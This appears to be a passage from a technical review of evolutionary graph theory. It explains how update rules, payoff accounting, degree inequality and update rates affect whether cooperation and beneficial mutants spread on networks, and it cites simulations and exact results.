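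An outer player has only one partner, so the hub receives its entire gift. A hub surrounded by 100 cooperators receives 10 at a cost of 1, for a payoff of 9. If the other star defects and its hub dies, the cooperating hub competes to replace it against outer players with a payoff of 0. If the cooperating hub dies instead, its outer players compete with a payoff of about −1 against a defecting hub with 0, a much smaller gap than the cooperating hub's advantage in the first case. Cooperators are also at a disadvantage to defectors inside a mixed star, but with 100 outer players on each star, their advantage between the stars outweighs that disadvantage once b exceeds about 0.05.

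If cooperation takes over, each hub earns 9 and each of the 200 outer players loses almost 1. The total payoff is about −182, whereas universal defection would give everyone 0. This couldn't happen on a network of equal degrees, where the critical ratio is always above 1 when it is positive.

Raising b makes the total positive, but most players can still lose. At b = 2, universal cooperation gives each hub about 199, while each outer player loses 0.98 because the hub splits b among 101 partners. If each player instead gave b to every partner, at a cost of c per partner, a hub would get 101 and an outer player 1. Averaging these payoffs over partners would give everyone 1.

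The same problem appears, less severely, in the two-degree example. With a fixed cost, accumulated payoffs and b = 4 (above Li and colleagues' threshold of 3.33), universal cooperation gives well-connected players 5.67 on average and poorly connected players 0.33. About 69 percent of the poorly connected players have only well-connected partners. These players receive 0.4 from each of their two partners and lose 1 by cooperating, so they end up with −0.2 even though everyone cooperates. Selection depends on how players' payoffs compare with those of their rivals for a vacancy, and it does not require any of them to be better off than if everyone defected.

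### Simulations with both kinds of payoff

Maciejewski and colleagues compared accumulated and averaged payoffs on networks with equal and unequal degrees. They set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S and T to cover prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, coordination games and games in which cooperation is always the better reply. For each combination, they recorded the average share of cooperators. On networks with unequal degrees, accumulated payoffs supported more cooperation, and averaging could remove this advantage.

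Their players used pairwise comparison instead of death-birth updating. A player copied its chosen neighbour with probability

(neighbour's fitness) / (neighbour's fitness + own fitness).

Suppose a defector with two neighbours compares itself with a cooperating hub that has ten, and half of each player's neighbours cooperate. With b = 5, c = 1 and exponential fitness, the accumulated payoffs are 5 for the defector and 15 for the hub. At δ = 0.1, the defector copies the hub with probability 0.73. If payoffs are averaged instead, they are 2.5 for the defector and 1.5 for the hub, and the probability falls to 0.48. Under accumulation, players copy the hub mainly because it has many partners, so its strategy spreads to its neighbours. A cooperating hub then benefits from the new cooperators around it, while a defecting hub is left with fewer cooperators to exploit.

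The comparison also depends on how often players meet. The usual models assume that each player plays every neighbour before each update. If each player instead starts one encounter with a random neighbour, a player with k neighbours has about 1 + k/m1 encounters, including those its neighbours start. In the two-degree example, that is 2.67 for a player with ten neighbours and 1.33 for a player with two, a ratio of 2 instead of 5. Maciejewski and colleagues found that uneven networks supported more cooperation than even ones when encounters were few, but almost the same amount when encounters were frequent.

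When payoffs are accumulated, setting the payoff for mutual defection, P, to 0 can affect the result. Adding 1 to all four entries of the payoff matrix leaves comparisons of averaged payoffs unchanged, but it adds 10 to the accumulated payoff of a player with ten neighbours and only 2 to that of a player with two. Under weak selection, this does not change the average chance of fixation for a randomly placed mutant, because a well-connected position helps both strategies equally. Under stronger selection, it can change who copies whom. The simulated advantage of uneven networks therefore applies to games with P = 0, and might be larger or smaller if every encounter also brought a fixed gain or loss.

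### Choosing a rule for a real situation

A cost per partner fits help that takes time or effort for each recipient, such as grooming another animal or looking after a friend's children. A fixed cost with a shared benefit fits a hunter who divides one catch among the neighbours, or a donor with a set budget. Some behaviour fits neither rule, such as an alarm call, which costs the caller once and may help every neighbour in full. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, a competing cooperator's payoff then exceeds a competing defector's by b − c instead of b − kc, and selection favours calling whenever b > c.

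Accumulated payoffs suit food, money and anything else that adds up across encounters, provided that extra partners bring extra encounters. Averaging is better if everyone has the same amount of time and divides it equally among their partners. When people imitate each other, the right choice also depends on what they can observe. A trader's neighbours may see total wealth, which favours accumulation, or only how well a typical deal turns out, which favours averaging.

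## What changes when reproduction comes before death, and under other update rules

Under birth-death updating, a player is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. In the donation game, this order can remove all of the advantage that a network gives cooperators.

### The vacancy scene with birth first

In the earlier death-birth example, a defector had ten neighbours, four of them cooperators, with b = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and averaged payoffs. The defector died, so its own payoff did not affect which neighbour replaced it. Under birth-death updating, it is alive and can reproduce. Its four cooperating neighbours give it an averaged payoff of 4 × 5/10 = 2 and a fitness of 1.20. The cooperators have lower fitness, 1.10 for three of them and 1.15 for the fourth.

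When one of the cooperators with ten neighbours reproduces, its offspring replaces the defector one time in ten, and the defector's offspring replaces it equally often. The two chances therefore differ only because of payoffs, which put them in the ratio 1.10 to 1.20, so the defector is more likely to replace the cooperator. The cooperator with two neighbours replaces the defector half the times it reproduces, while the defector replaces it only one time in ten. Without payoffs, this cooperator would be 5 times as likely to replace the defector as to be replaced by it, and payoffs reduce that to 4.8 times. Payoffs therefore favour the defector in all four contests, whereas under death-birth updating the same payoffs raised the chance of a cooperator taking the defector's place from 40 to 40.6 percent.

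When reproduction comes first, cooperators compete with the player they have just helped. If everyone has k neighbours and selection is weak, the clustering is the same for both orders of events, so a cooperator linked to a defector has on average one more helper among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector is also helped by the cooperator and gives no help in return. The two therefore have the same number of helpers on average, and the cooperator's average payoff is lower by kc, the cost of helping its k neighbours, however large b is.

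Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) show in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, on networks where every node has the same degree, weak selection under birth-death updating never favours cooperation, wherever the first cooperators are placed.

### Imitation and pairwise comparison

Ohtsuki and Nowak also study a rule they call imitation. A random player either keeps its strategy or copies one of its k neighbours, with probabilities proportional to the fitness of these k + 1 players. The rule differs from death-birth updating only in that the player's own fitness counts. On a network of equal degrees, selection then favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k + 2.

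The extra 2 comes from contests between the reconsidering player and its neighbours. Under weak selection, a fraction k/(k + 2) of the contests between a cooperator and a defector are between two neighbours of the reconsidering player, and the cooperator has one extra helper in these. The other 2/(k + 2) involve the reconsidering player itself, and there the cooperator has no extra helper. On average the cooperator leads by

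b × k/(k + 2) − kc,

which is positive when b/c exceeds k + 2.

Pairwise comparison, in which a player compares itself with one random neighbour, leaves only contests between linked players. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that it leads to exactly the same replicator equation as birth-death updating, so cooperation never spreads in the donation game. In that equation the network's contribution to A's advantage is

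h = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).

Here S − T and R − P have equal weight, whereas under death-birth updating R − P has k + 1 times the weight of S − T.

The next table compares the rules for k = 4. The snowdrift columns give the stable fraction of cooperators. The last column gives the tipping point of the earlier coordination game with a = 2.8.

| Update rule | Donation game: b/c must exceed | Snowdrift, b = 3, c = 2 | Snowdrift, b = 2.6, c = 2 | Coordination |
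|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | no threshold | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | no threshold | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Imitation | 6 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Death-birth | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, R + S and T + P are both 3, so under birth-death updating h is zero and the stable fraction of cooperators is one half for every k. Birth-death updating raises cooperation above the well-mixed level if b/c is greater than 3/2 and lowers it if b/c is smaller. Near that value, the two update rules can give very different results. With b = 2.6, c = 2 and three neighbours per player, cooperators take over under death-birth updating but make up only 12.5 percent of the population under birth-death updating.

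Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in simulations that a lattice can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, which once seemed to contradict the theory for death-birth updating, which predicts an increase. The update rule helps to explain the difference. One of the rules they simulated was pairwise comparison, for which Ohtsuki and Nowak also predict a decrease when b/c is below 3/2. The simulations did not use weak selection, so the agreement is only qualitative.

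### The step at which payoff counts

Birth-death and death-birth updating differ in two respects. The order of events changes, and so does the step at which payoff matters, since fitness affects the choice among the whole population in one rule and the choice among a few neighbours in the other. Allen and colleagues, in their 2019 work on networks where all players have the same total tie strength, separate the two by also letting payoff affect death. This gives four rules, with a capital letter marking the step at which payoff counts:

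| Rule | What happens | Distance between rivals | Can selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dB | A random player dies, and its fitter neighbours are more likely to fill the place | two links | yes |
| bD | A random player reproduces, and its less fit neighbours are more likely to be replaced | two links | yes |
| Bd | Fitter players are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour | one link | no |
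| Db | Less fit players are more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the place | one link | no |

The result therefore depends on whether payoff affects the first or the second step, not on whether birth or death comes first. If payoff affects the second step, the rivals are all neighbours of one player, so they are two links apart through it. They compete either to fill its place or to avoid being replaced by its offspring. If payoff affects the first step, a player does well if its payoff is higher than those of its immediate neighbours. Fit neighbours harm it under Bd because their offspring may replace it, and under Db because they rarely die and leave room.

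The coalescence times from the random-walk theory show the same thing. With rivals one link away, the comparison of costs and help requires b(t2 − t1) > c × t1, instead of b(t3 − t1) > c × t2. On the networks Allen and colleagues study, t1 is always N − 1 and t2 is always N − 2, so the condition becomes

−b > (N − 1)c.

This condition does not depend on how the links are arranged. It is the same condition as for a complete network, and no positive b and c satisfy it.

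Antal and colleagues' model of a mutant with a constant advantage, described earlier, applied fitness at death. That was harmless for a small constant advantage, but in a donation game, applying fitness at death instead of birth would turn dB into Db and remove any chance for cooperation.

Allen and colleagues extend the argument to benefits that spread beyond one link. Some microbes release useful chemicals, such as iron-capturing molecules, that drift past the nearest cells. In a large population, selection under Bd or Db favours producing such a chemical only if the producer gains more from its own share than it loses by making the chemical. Under dB or bD, the share that reaches an average neighbour also counts towards the gain. In either case, benefits that spread as far as the producer's rivals or further make no difference, because they help the rivals as much as they help the producer's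 own kind.

### Effective degree

On these networks, players can still differ in how many neighbours they have and in how they divide their time among them. A player's Simpson degree is 1 divided by the probability of picking the same neighbour in two independent random picks, each weighted by tie strength. A player who spends half the time with one neighbour and a tenth with each of five others picks the same one twice with probability 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, so the Simpson degree is about 3.3, although the player has six neighbours.

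The effective degree κ combines these values for the whole network. It is their harmonic mean, weighted by τ_i, the time two random walks from player i take to meet again. Under dB or bD updating, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = κ(N − 2)/(N − 2κ),

which is Chen's formula for equal degrees with κ in place of k.

In one of the paper's examples, 30 players have a mean degree of 5.6, but with suitable tie strengths the effective degree κ is only 2.47 and the critical ratio is 2.76. Another example joins a ring and a complete network of equal size with very weak ties. With 50 players in each, κ is 3.84 and the critical ratio is 4.08, even though cooperation could never evolve on the complete network alone, where each player has 49 strong ties. As both parts grow, the mean degree rises without limit while κ approaches 4.

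A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values, so players who concentrate on a few close partners keep κ low even when others spread their time over hundreds. For most of Allen and colleagues' random networks, the plain harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees was a good estimate of κ. The two-degree example is not in this class because all its links are equally strong, so a player with ten neighbours has five times the total tie strength of a player with two.

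### Birth-death updating favours poorly connected positions

Without selection, a mutant's chance of taking over is proportional to its degree k under death-birth updating but to 1/k under birth-death updating. Antal and colleagues explain that under birth-death updating, a well-connected mutant is likely to be replaced by a neighbour before it can reproduce. In the two-degree example, every player reproduces once per round of N steps on average under this rule, but a player with ten neighbours is replaced about 1.67 times per round and a player with two neighbours about 0.33 times.

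Half the players in this example have each degree, so switching the rule simply exchanges the two chances:

| Starting position | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | 1/300 | 1/60 |
| 10 neighbours | 1/60 | 1/300 |

The average fixation probability is 1/100 under both rules, but a simulation that always introduces mutants at hubs would make the same strategy look successful under one rule and unsuccessful under the other, even without a game.

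Unequal degrees reduce the effective population size under death-birth updating, which weakens selection. Under birth-death updating, it stays at N in Antal and colleagues' approximation for networks with uncorrelated degrees. In the two-degree example, a randomly placed mutant with a constant advantage of s = 0.01 therefore has about a 1.6 percent chance of taking over under birth-death updating, compared with 1.4 percent under death-birth updating.

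### Stars amplify selection under one rule and suppress it under the other

A network amplifies selection if it raises the fixation probability of beneficial mutants and lowers that of harmful ones, compared with a well-mixed population. It suppresses selection if it does the opposite. These definitions apply when mutants have constant fitness r and residents have fitness 1, so players do not affect one another's payoffs.

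A large star is an amplifier under birth-death updating. The outer players' offspring all land on the hub, so the hub is replaced often, and a fitter type occupies it for more of the time than its share of the outer players. The type on the hub can then spread to the outer places, faster if it is fitter. Fitness therefore counts twice when a lineage spreads from one outer place to another. If j of the n outer players are mutants, the hub is a mutant for a fraction jr/(jr + n − j) of the time. While it is, it reproduces r times as fast as a resident would. Multiplying the rates shows that the number of outer mutants is r² times as likely to rise as to fall, compared with r times in a well-mixed population.

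Under death-birth updating, fitness almost never matters on a star, because only the hub's death starts a contest. In a star of 100 players, that is one death in 100. The exact formulas give these chances for a mutant with r = 1.1 in a random place:

| Network of 100 players | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Star | 17.0% | 1.1% |

A mutant with no advantage would have a 1 percent chance, so death-birth updating on a star removes nearly all the benefit of being 10 percent fitter.

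Ordinary networks show the same pattern less strongly. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, calculated fixation probabilities for small random networks at several values of r. Almost all networks of unequal degrees amplified selection under birth-death updating, and nearly all suppressed it under death-birth updating. Hindersin and Traulsen found no death-birth amplifier among networks of up to 14 players. *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations* (2018) confirms the birth-death result for networks of up to 10 players. About 95 percent of the 11,117 networks with eight players are amplifiers.

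Hindersin and Traulsen caution that the effects may be weak, because fixation probabilities on most networks are close to the well-mixed value. *Motion, fixation probability and the choice of an evolutionary process* (2019) notes that the pattern was established only for fairly small networks and for rules in which fitness affects reproduction. The two rules do not always conflict. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) constructs networks that amplify selection under both, for mutants up to 20 percent fitter than residents.

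### What decides the rule in a real population

In real populations, births and deaths do not strictly alternate. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, model two ways a player can lose its place. A neighbour's offspring may displace it, as under birth-death updating, or it may die of natural causes and leave its neighbours to compete for the vacancy. The balance between the two depends on the natural death rate, measured relative to a resident's birth rate of 1.

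For a beneficial mutant on a large star, they find that selection is suppressed once the natural death rate is well above 1/√N. That bound is 0.1 for 100 players and 0.01 for 10,000. In the limit of a very large star, the fixation probability becomes

(r − 1)/(r + 4d),

where d is the natural death rate, compared with (r − 1)/r in a well-mixed population. With r = 1.1 and d = 0.5, it is 3.2 percent instead of 9.1 percent. Simulations with 4 to 50 players and r = 3 showed the star switching from amplifier to suppressor below the bound. Since most organisms die of something other than being pushed out by a neighbour's offspring, large stars probably suppress selection in nature, if they occur there at all. The model's stars also let an offspring replace its own parent, which the usual version does not.

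A simpler way to combine the rules is to make each step death-birth with probability z and birth-death otherwise. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, proposed this mixture for games because they found it troubling that the fate of cooperation should depend on a simplifying assumption. On a network of equal degrees, selection favours cooperation if

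b/c > k/z.

The cooperator's k acts of help lower its payoff in every contest, but it has its extra helper only in the share z of contests that follow a death. With four neighbours and an even mixture of the two rules, the threshold is 8. If only one step in ten is death-birth, it is 40. The threshold rises gradually as z falls, and cooperation is ruled out completely only when z is zero.

In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the mixture to networks of unequal degrees, though for neutral mutants and mutants of constant fitness rather than for games. For the two-degree example, their formula gives a neutral mutant a (10 − 8z)/600 chance of taking over if it starts with two neighbours and a (2 + 8z)/600 chance if it starts with ten. Both are 1/100 when z = 1/2. They prove that, with an even mixture, a neutral mutant has a 1/N chance of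 taking over on every network, wherever it starts.

On one network of seven players, a mutant starting in a particular place has less than a 1/7 chance of taking over under either pure rule, but more than 1/7 when the rules are mixed with z slightly below one half. Brewster and colleagues also describe an earlier proof that with any share of death-birth steps, however small, a network can amplify selection only over a limited range of fitness advantages.

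### Weighted networks where cooperation invades with birth first

Allen and colleagues' negative result for birth-death updating covers only networks where everyone has the same total tie strength. They left open whether any other weighted network could favour cooperation. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, shows that on any network with at least six places and a path that visits each place once, suitable tie strengths let selection favour cooperation at any b/c above 1. This result holds for averaged payoffs and weak selection, where cooperation (A) is favoured if ρA is greater than ρB.

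The construction depends on places that send out offspring but rarely receive any. Suppose a player at the end of a path has a single tie of strength 1, and its neighbour also has a tie of strength 99 to a third player. The end player's offspring always replace the neighbour, while the neighbour's offspring replace the end player only one time in a hundred. The end player therefore keeps its strategy for a long time, and that strategy keeps spreading to the two players beyond it. Chowdhury calls the protected place a pin and the group that follows it a domain.

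A path of six has room for two such domains of three players each. Most of the time, all the players in a domain use the same strategy. A cooperating domain then earns about b − c per player and a defecting one about 0, so competition between domains favours cooperators whenever b exceeds c. Two stars joined at their hubs compete in a similar way under death-birth updating.

Smaller networks offer less protection. Adjusting the tie strengths can bring the threshold close to 1.5 on a ring of five players, 3 on a ring of four and 7 on a path of five, but no lower. The value for the path assumes that mutants are equally likely to appear at any position. If mutants arise among newborns instead, the path of five never favours cooperation, because newborns seldom appear in the protected positions.

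A threshold close to 1 requires some ties to be enormously stronger than others. Nearly every birth then replaces a player with another of the same strategy, so change is very slow. Chowdhury cites a numerical survey of unweighted networks with three to eight players that found none where birth-death updating gave cooperation an advantage in the donation game. Unequal degrees alone are apparently not enough to give cooperation an advantage under this rule, at least in small populations.

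### When hubs change strategy less often

Under the rules so far, either all players had the same chance of updating or that chance depended on fitness. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* keeps the death-birth contest with averaged payoffs but gives each player its own update rate, which sets how often it reconsiders its strategy.

The paper compares four kinds of network with about 100 players and a mean degree of 6: lattices, small-world networks, random networks and scale-free networks. Each estimate comes from ten million simulated runs with δ = 0.01. When each player updates at a rate of 1/k, where k is the player's degree, the ranking found for equal rates reverses, and the scale-free network goes from the worst of the four for cooperation to the best. Making the rate fall faster with degree, as 1/k² or 1/k³, strengthens the reversal. If players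 update at a rate of k, so that hubs update most often, the ranking is the same as for equal rates, but the differences between networks are larger.

Two stars joined at their hubs show why cooperation does better when hubs rarely update. To take over, cooperation has to reach one hub, spread to the outer players around it, and then do the same in the other star. A cooperating hub that updates often is likely to copy a remaining defector before its own star has become cooperative. If it rarely updates, its neighbours have time to copy it, and their help then raises its payoff. A defecting hub that rarely updates also keeps its strategy for longer, but it turns its neighbours into defectors and loses the help it was exploiting.

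The paper's exact formula gives these critical ratios for the joined stars:

| Update rate | 10 outer players on each star | 100 outer players on each star |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Equal for all | 2.67 | 2.52 |
| k | 8.2 | 53 |

With slow hubs, each star nearly always has a single strategy by the time the hubs compete, so the condition for cooperation to succeed is only slightly stricter than b > c. With fast hubs, a star usually contains both strategies, and defectors have the advantage within it.

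The same effect can be seen in the number of extra helpers a competing cooperator has, which averages about one when everyone updates equally often. If the average is Q, the threshold becomes roughly m1/Q. Slow hubs raise Q above 1, which can bring the threshold below the mean degree. Fast hubs have the opposite effect. The paper's rule of thumb for large networks is that, to favour cooperation, the player with more neighbours in any linked pair should update less often. When everyone has a similar number of neighbours, variation in update rates that is unrelated to position hardly changes the threshold.

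The paper also describes a search for the update rates that minimise the critical ratio on a given network. On scale-free networks, the search lowers the update rates of hubs and raises those of players with few neighbours. Even on a lattice, where all degrees are equal, the best rates are unequal.

A mutant's starting position also matters more when hubs update less often. Without selection, its chance of taking over is proportional to its degree k divided by its update rate, and so to k² when the rate is 1/k. In the two-degree example, a mutant with ten neighbours would then have a 1.9 percent chance and one with two neighbours a 0.08 percent chance, compared with 1.67 and 0.33 percent when everyone updates equally often.

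Whether well-connected people change their behaviour less often is an empirical question. The studies the paper cites show that people differ in how quickly they process information and make decisions, but not that slower people have more contacts. If well-connected people instead reconsider more often, perhaps because they see more alternatives, the same theory predicts that unequal degrees make cooperation harder to establish.

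## Strong selection, scale-free simulations and experiments with people

Under weak selection, unequal degrees help cooperation only on some networks and with some ways of counting payoffs. Yet in 2014 Maciejewski and colleagues described an emerging consensus that unequal degrees generally help. That view began with simulations that used strong selection. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation does well on scale-free networks, and *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the result to a wider range of games.

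### Simulations on scale-free networks

The 2006 simulations set R = 1 and P = 0 and vary T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. These ranges cover prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and coordination games. The networks have 10,000 players with a mean degree of 4, and half of the players, chosen at random, start as cooperators.

In each generation, everyone plays every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Each player then looks at one random neighbour and may copy it, but only if the neighbour earned more. The probability of copying is

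(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (larger of their two degrees × D),

where D is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single encounter. This is a form of pairwise comparison. The formula has no baseline fitness to dilute the game, so selection is strong. For each game, Santos and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 10,000 generations and averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000.

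Their scale-free networks follow the Barabási–Albert model, in which players join one at a time and each newcomer is more likely to link to players who already have many links. The oldest and best-connected players therefore tend to be linked to one another. On these networks, cooperators eliminated defectors in every snowdrift game and survived in many prisoner's dilemmas. When the researchers shuffled the links without changing anyone's degree, cooperation became less robust but still did much better than in a well-mixed population. Raising T, the reward for exploiting a cooperator, did little to reduce cooperation on scale-free networks, but lowering S, the payoff of the exploited cooperator, remained a serious threat to it.

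The results were much the same for populations of 100 to 100,000 and when players updated one at a time. But the main comparison is with a complete network, which differs from the others in mean degree as well as spread of degrees. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) gives a cleaner comparison, with 1,000 players and a mean degree of 4 on every network. In its prisoner's dilemmas, defectors dominated throughout when all degrees were equal, while cooperators could dominate on scale-free networks. Networks with a moderate spread of degrees gave intermediate results.

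Links between hubs explain part of the effect. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, studied which players cooperated on shuffled networks of 4,000 players, with S = P = 0. On the original Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single cluster held together by hubs. After shuffling, they sometimes formed several clusters, which were easier for defectors to invade. For T between 1.2 and 1.9, most of the cooperation came from players who kept switching strategies. Cooperation on the shuffled networks still survived at higher T than on random networks without large hubs.

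### Why a defecting hub undermines itself

When payoffs accumulate, players tend to copy a hub whether it cooperates or defects. This eventually helps a cooperating hub and hurts a defecting one.

Suppose two hubs with ten neighbours each are linked to each other. One cooperates and the other defects, and four of each hub's other nine neighbours cooperate. Take R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0. The cooperating hub earns 4. The defecting hub earns 1.5 from each of its five cooperating neighbours, including the other hub, or 7.5 in total.

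At first, neighbours are also more likely to copy the defecting hub than the cooperating hub. A cooperator whose two neighbours are the defecting hub and another cooperator earns 1. If it compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with probability (7.5 − 1)/15 = 0.43. A defector whose two neighbours are the cooperating hub and another defector earns 1.5, and if it compares itself with the hub, the probability of copying is (4 − 1.5)/15 = 0.17.

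If all nine neighbours of each hub eventually copy it, the cooperating hub earns 9 and the defecting hub only 1.5. The defecting hub then copies the cooperating hub with probability 0.5 each time it compares their earnings. The cooperating hub can't copy the defecting hub, because players copy only those who earn more.

| | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the neighbours copy | 4 | 7.5 |
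| After the neighbours copy | 9 | 1.5 |

The cooperating hub must survive the first stage, when it earns less than the defecting hub and has a 0.23 probability of copying it at each comparison. Pacheco and colleagues find that a cooperating hub usually converts poorly connected neighbours before it converts another hub, because those neighbours earn less and are easier to overtake.

The advantage disappears on dense networks. When payoffs were equivalent to those of a donation game with b/c = 9, cooperation hardly survived on scale-free networks with a mean degree above about 10. When each cooperator instead divided one fixed contribution among all its games, cooperation survived up to mean degrees about four times as high.

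### How this differs from the weak-selection theory

The simulations and the exact death-birth theory disagree about the effect of unequal degrees, but they use different models and different measures of success.

| | Scale-free simulations | Weak-selection death-birth theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | A player and one random neighbour | All neighbours of a player who died |
| Effect of a player's own payoff on keeping its strategy | A player never copies anyone who earned less | None |
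| Payoffs | Accumulated | Averaged in most exact results |
| Selection | Strong | δ close to zero |
| Start | Half the population cooperates | One cooperator |
| Measure | Average share of cooperators | Fixation probability |

In the simulations, a hub that earns more than all its neighbours never changes its strategy. Under death-birth updating, the same hub dies as often as any other node, and its strategy survives there only if a neighbour with that strategy fills the vacancy. A cooperating hub's strategy is therefore fairly safe only once its neighbours have copied it.

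Accumulated payoffs matter just as much, because they make a hub worth copying. Averaging payoffs can remove this advantage, as described earlier. The hub mechanism also works without pairwise comparison. Under death-birth updating on two large stars joined at their hubs, accumulated payoffs bring the critical ratio close to 1.

Suppose a single cooperator enters a population of defectors in a prisoner's dilemma with P = 0 and S at or below zero. It earns zero or less, however many neighbours it has, while each neighbour earns T from it. Under Santos and colleagues' rule, no neighbour ever copies it, so its fixation probability is zero on every network. Cooperation therefore fails the test ρA > 1/N in the same prisoner's dilemmas in which it can thrive when half the population cooperates at the start.

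Pacheco and colleagues show that scale-free networks can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a coordination game for the population as a whole. Cooperation tends to spread when its share is above a tipping point and shrink when it is below. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) find the same pattern on networks with unequal degrees in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, but on networks with equal degrees, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist. Under weak selection, Chen's replicator equation rules out a tipping point in the donation game on the networks it covers.

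Poncela and colleagues also tried a mean-field model with one equation for each degree, which allows well-connected players to cooperate more than others. It described the simulations well when all well-connected players started as cooperators, but it failed to reproduce the level of cooperation when the starting strategies were arbitrary. Tracking degrees alone is therefore not enough to predict the level of cooperation in general, even with strong selection and accumulated payoffs.

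Changing only how players copy can also reverse the ranking of networks. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues, 2014), each player adopts whichever strategy has the higher average payoff among itself and its neighbours, with payoffs added up over several rounds. The networks have 1,024 players and a mean degree of 6. When the temptation to defect, T, was 1.9, cooperation stayed fairly common on random and small-world networks but almost vanished on scale-free ones, with as many as 30 rounds added up. Cooperators did not tend to occupy the hubs. At T = 1.5, scale-free networks again supported cooperation well, so the reversal applies only when the temptation to defect is high.

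### When unequal degrees go too far

If some inequality helps, more need not help further. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, varied the spread of degrees gradually in networks of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4. Their players used pairwise comparison with accumulated payoffs, and copied a random neighbour with probability

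1 / (1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff))),

where β is the selection strength. Their payoffs are those of a donation game with R fixed at 1. The three main settings correspond to b/c of about 7.7, 5 and 3.9.

At β = 0.3, cooperation won reliably over the widest range of games when the spread of degrees was intermediate. In large networks of this kind, the share of players with degree k falls off as a power of k, and cooperation did best with exponents between about 2.1 and 2.7. A smaller exponent means larger hubs, and the Barabási–Albert model has an exponent of 3. Cooperation failed in the harsher games when degrees were more equal, while greater inequality made the outcome depend increasingly on which strategies the best-connected players started with.

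The last result follows from the hub mechanism. When many hubs compete, cooperating hubs have time to gain from their converts and overtake defecting ones. If a few players dominate the whole network, their starting strategies can decide the outcome before that happens. When half the population cooperates at the start, each of those players is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. Pinheiro and Hartmann found a strong correlation between the hubs' starting strategies and the final outcome in this range, and only weak correlations for other players. Even with a cooperating hub, cooperation rarely lasts if there are few other cooperators.

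Selection at β = 0.3, which they describe as weak, can be modest between two poorly connected players but overwhelming near a hub. For example, a cooperating hub with 50 cooperating neighbours has a payoff of 50, and a defecting neighbour with a payoff of 2.5 would copy it with a probability of more than 0.999999. Li and colleagues raised this problem when they required the payoff of the best-connected player to be small relative to baseline fitness.

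Yang, Wu and Du (2012), in *Evolutionary games on scale-free networks with tunable degree distribution*, found a degree exponent at which cooperation is highest. On more uneven networks, hubs were no longer certain to be cooperators. The best exponent depends on the game, the selection strength and how players copy one another, so it should not be read as a property of real societies.

### Death-birth updating under strong selection

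None of these simulations uses death-birth updating. On a long ring, the earlier argument for a threshold of 2 also holds under strong selection if fitness is exponential, because the odds between two rivals then depend only on the difference between their payoffs. For any value of δ, if b/c exceeds 2, a block of cooperators is more likely to grow than to shrink as long as at least three cooperators and three defectors remain.

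Strong selection makes it harder for a lone cooperator to start spreading. When it competes for a vacancy, its payoff is 2c below its rival's. With c = 1 and δ = 1, it wins only 12 percent of these contests. If b = 3, it still has about a 7.6 percent chance of taking over a very long ring, because a block of cooperators that reaches three players tends to keep growing. If b = 1.5, its chance approaches zero as the ring gets longer.

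Exact results for strong selection are otherwise scarce. The 2015 proof that two strategies can coexist on infinite lattices does not assume weak selection, but it too applies only where all degrees are equal. For general networks, the hardness result of Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, described at the start, makes an efficient method unlikely.

Chowdhury cites a way to construct networks that can favour cooperation under death-birth updating for any b/c above 1 and any fixed selection strength δ > 0, provided the networks are large enough. This result uses accumulated payoffs and exponential fitness. For birth-death updating with averaged payoffs, Chowdhury proves that cooperation never has an advantage when b ≤ c, however strong selection is.

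When no formula is available, one can try to predict the outcome from the early stages of a run. In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) simulate death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each run starts with mostly cooperators and a small share of defectors, and ends when either the cooperators take over (recovery) or the defectors do (collapse).

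At every step in the first part of each run, the researchers record the numbers of cooperators, defectors and links of each type (between two cooperators, between two defectors, and between one of each). They then train five kinds of neural network on these records to predict which strategy will win. The two most accurate kinds were designed to find patterns in sequences. Predictions improved with longer records, stronger selection and a greater advantage to defecting, and they also depended on the structure of the network of players. Stronger selection probably helps because it reduces the influence of chance, which makes the result hard to predict from the early steps when selection is weak.

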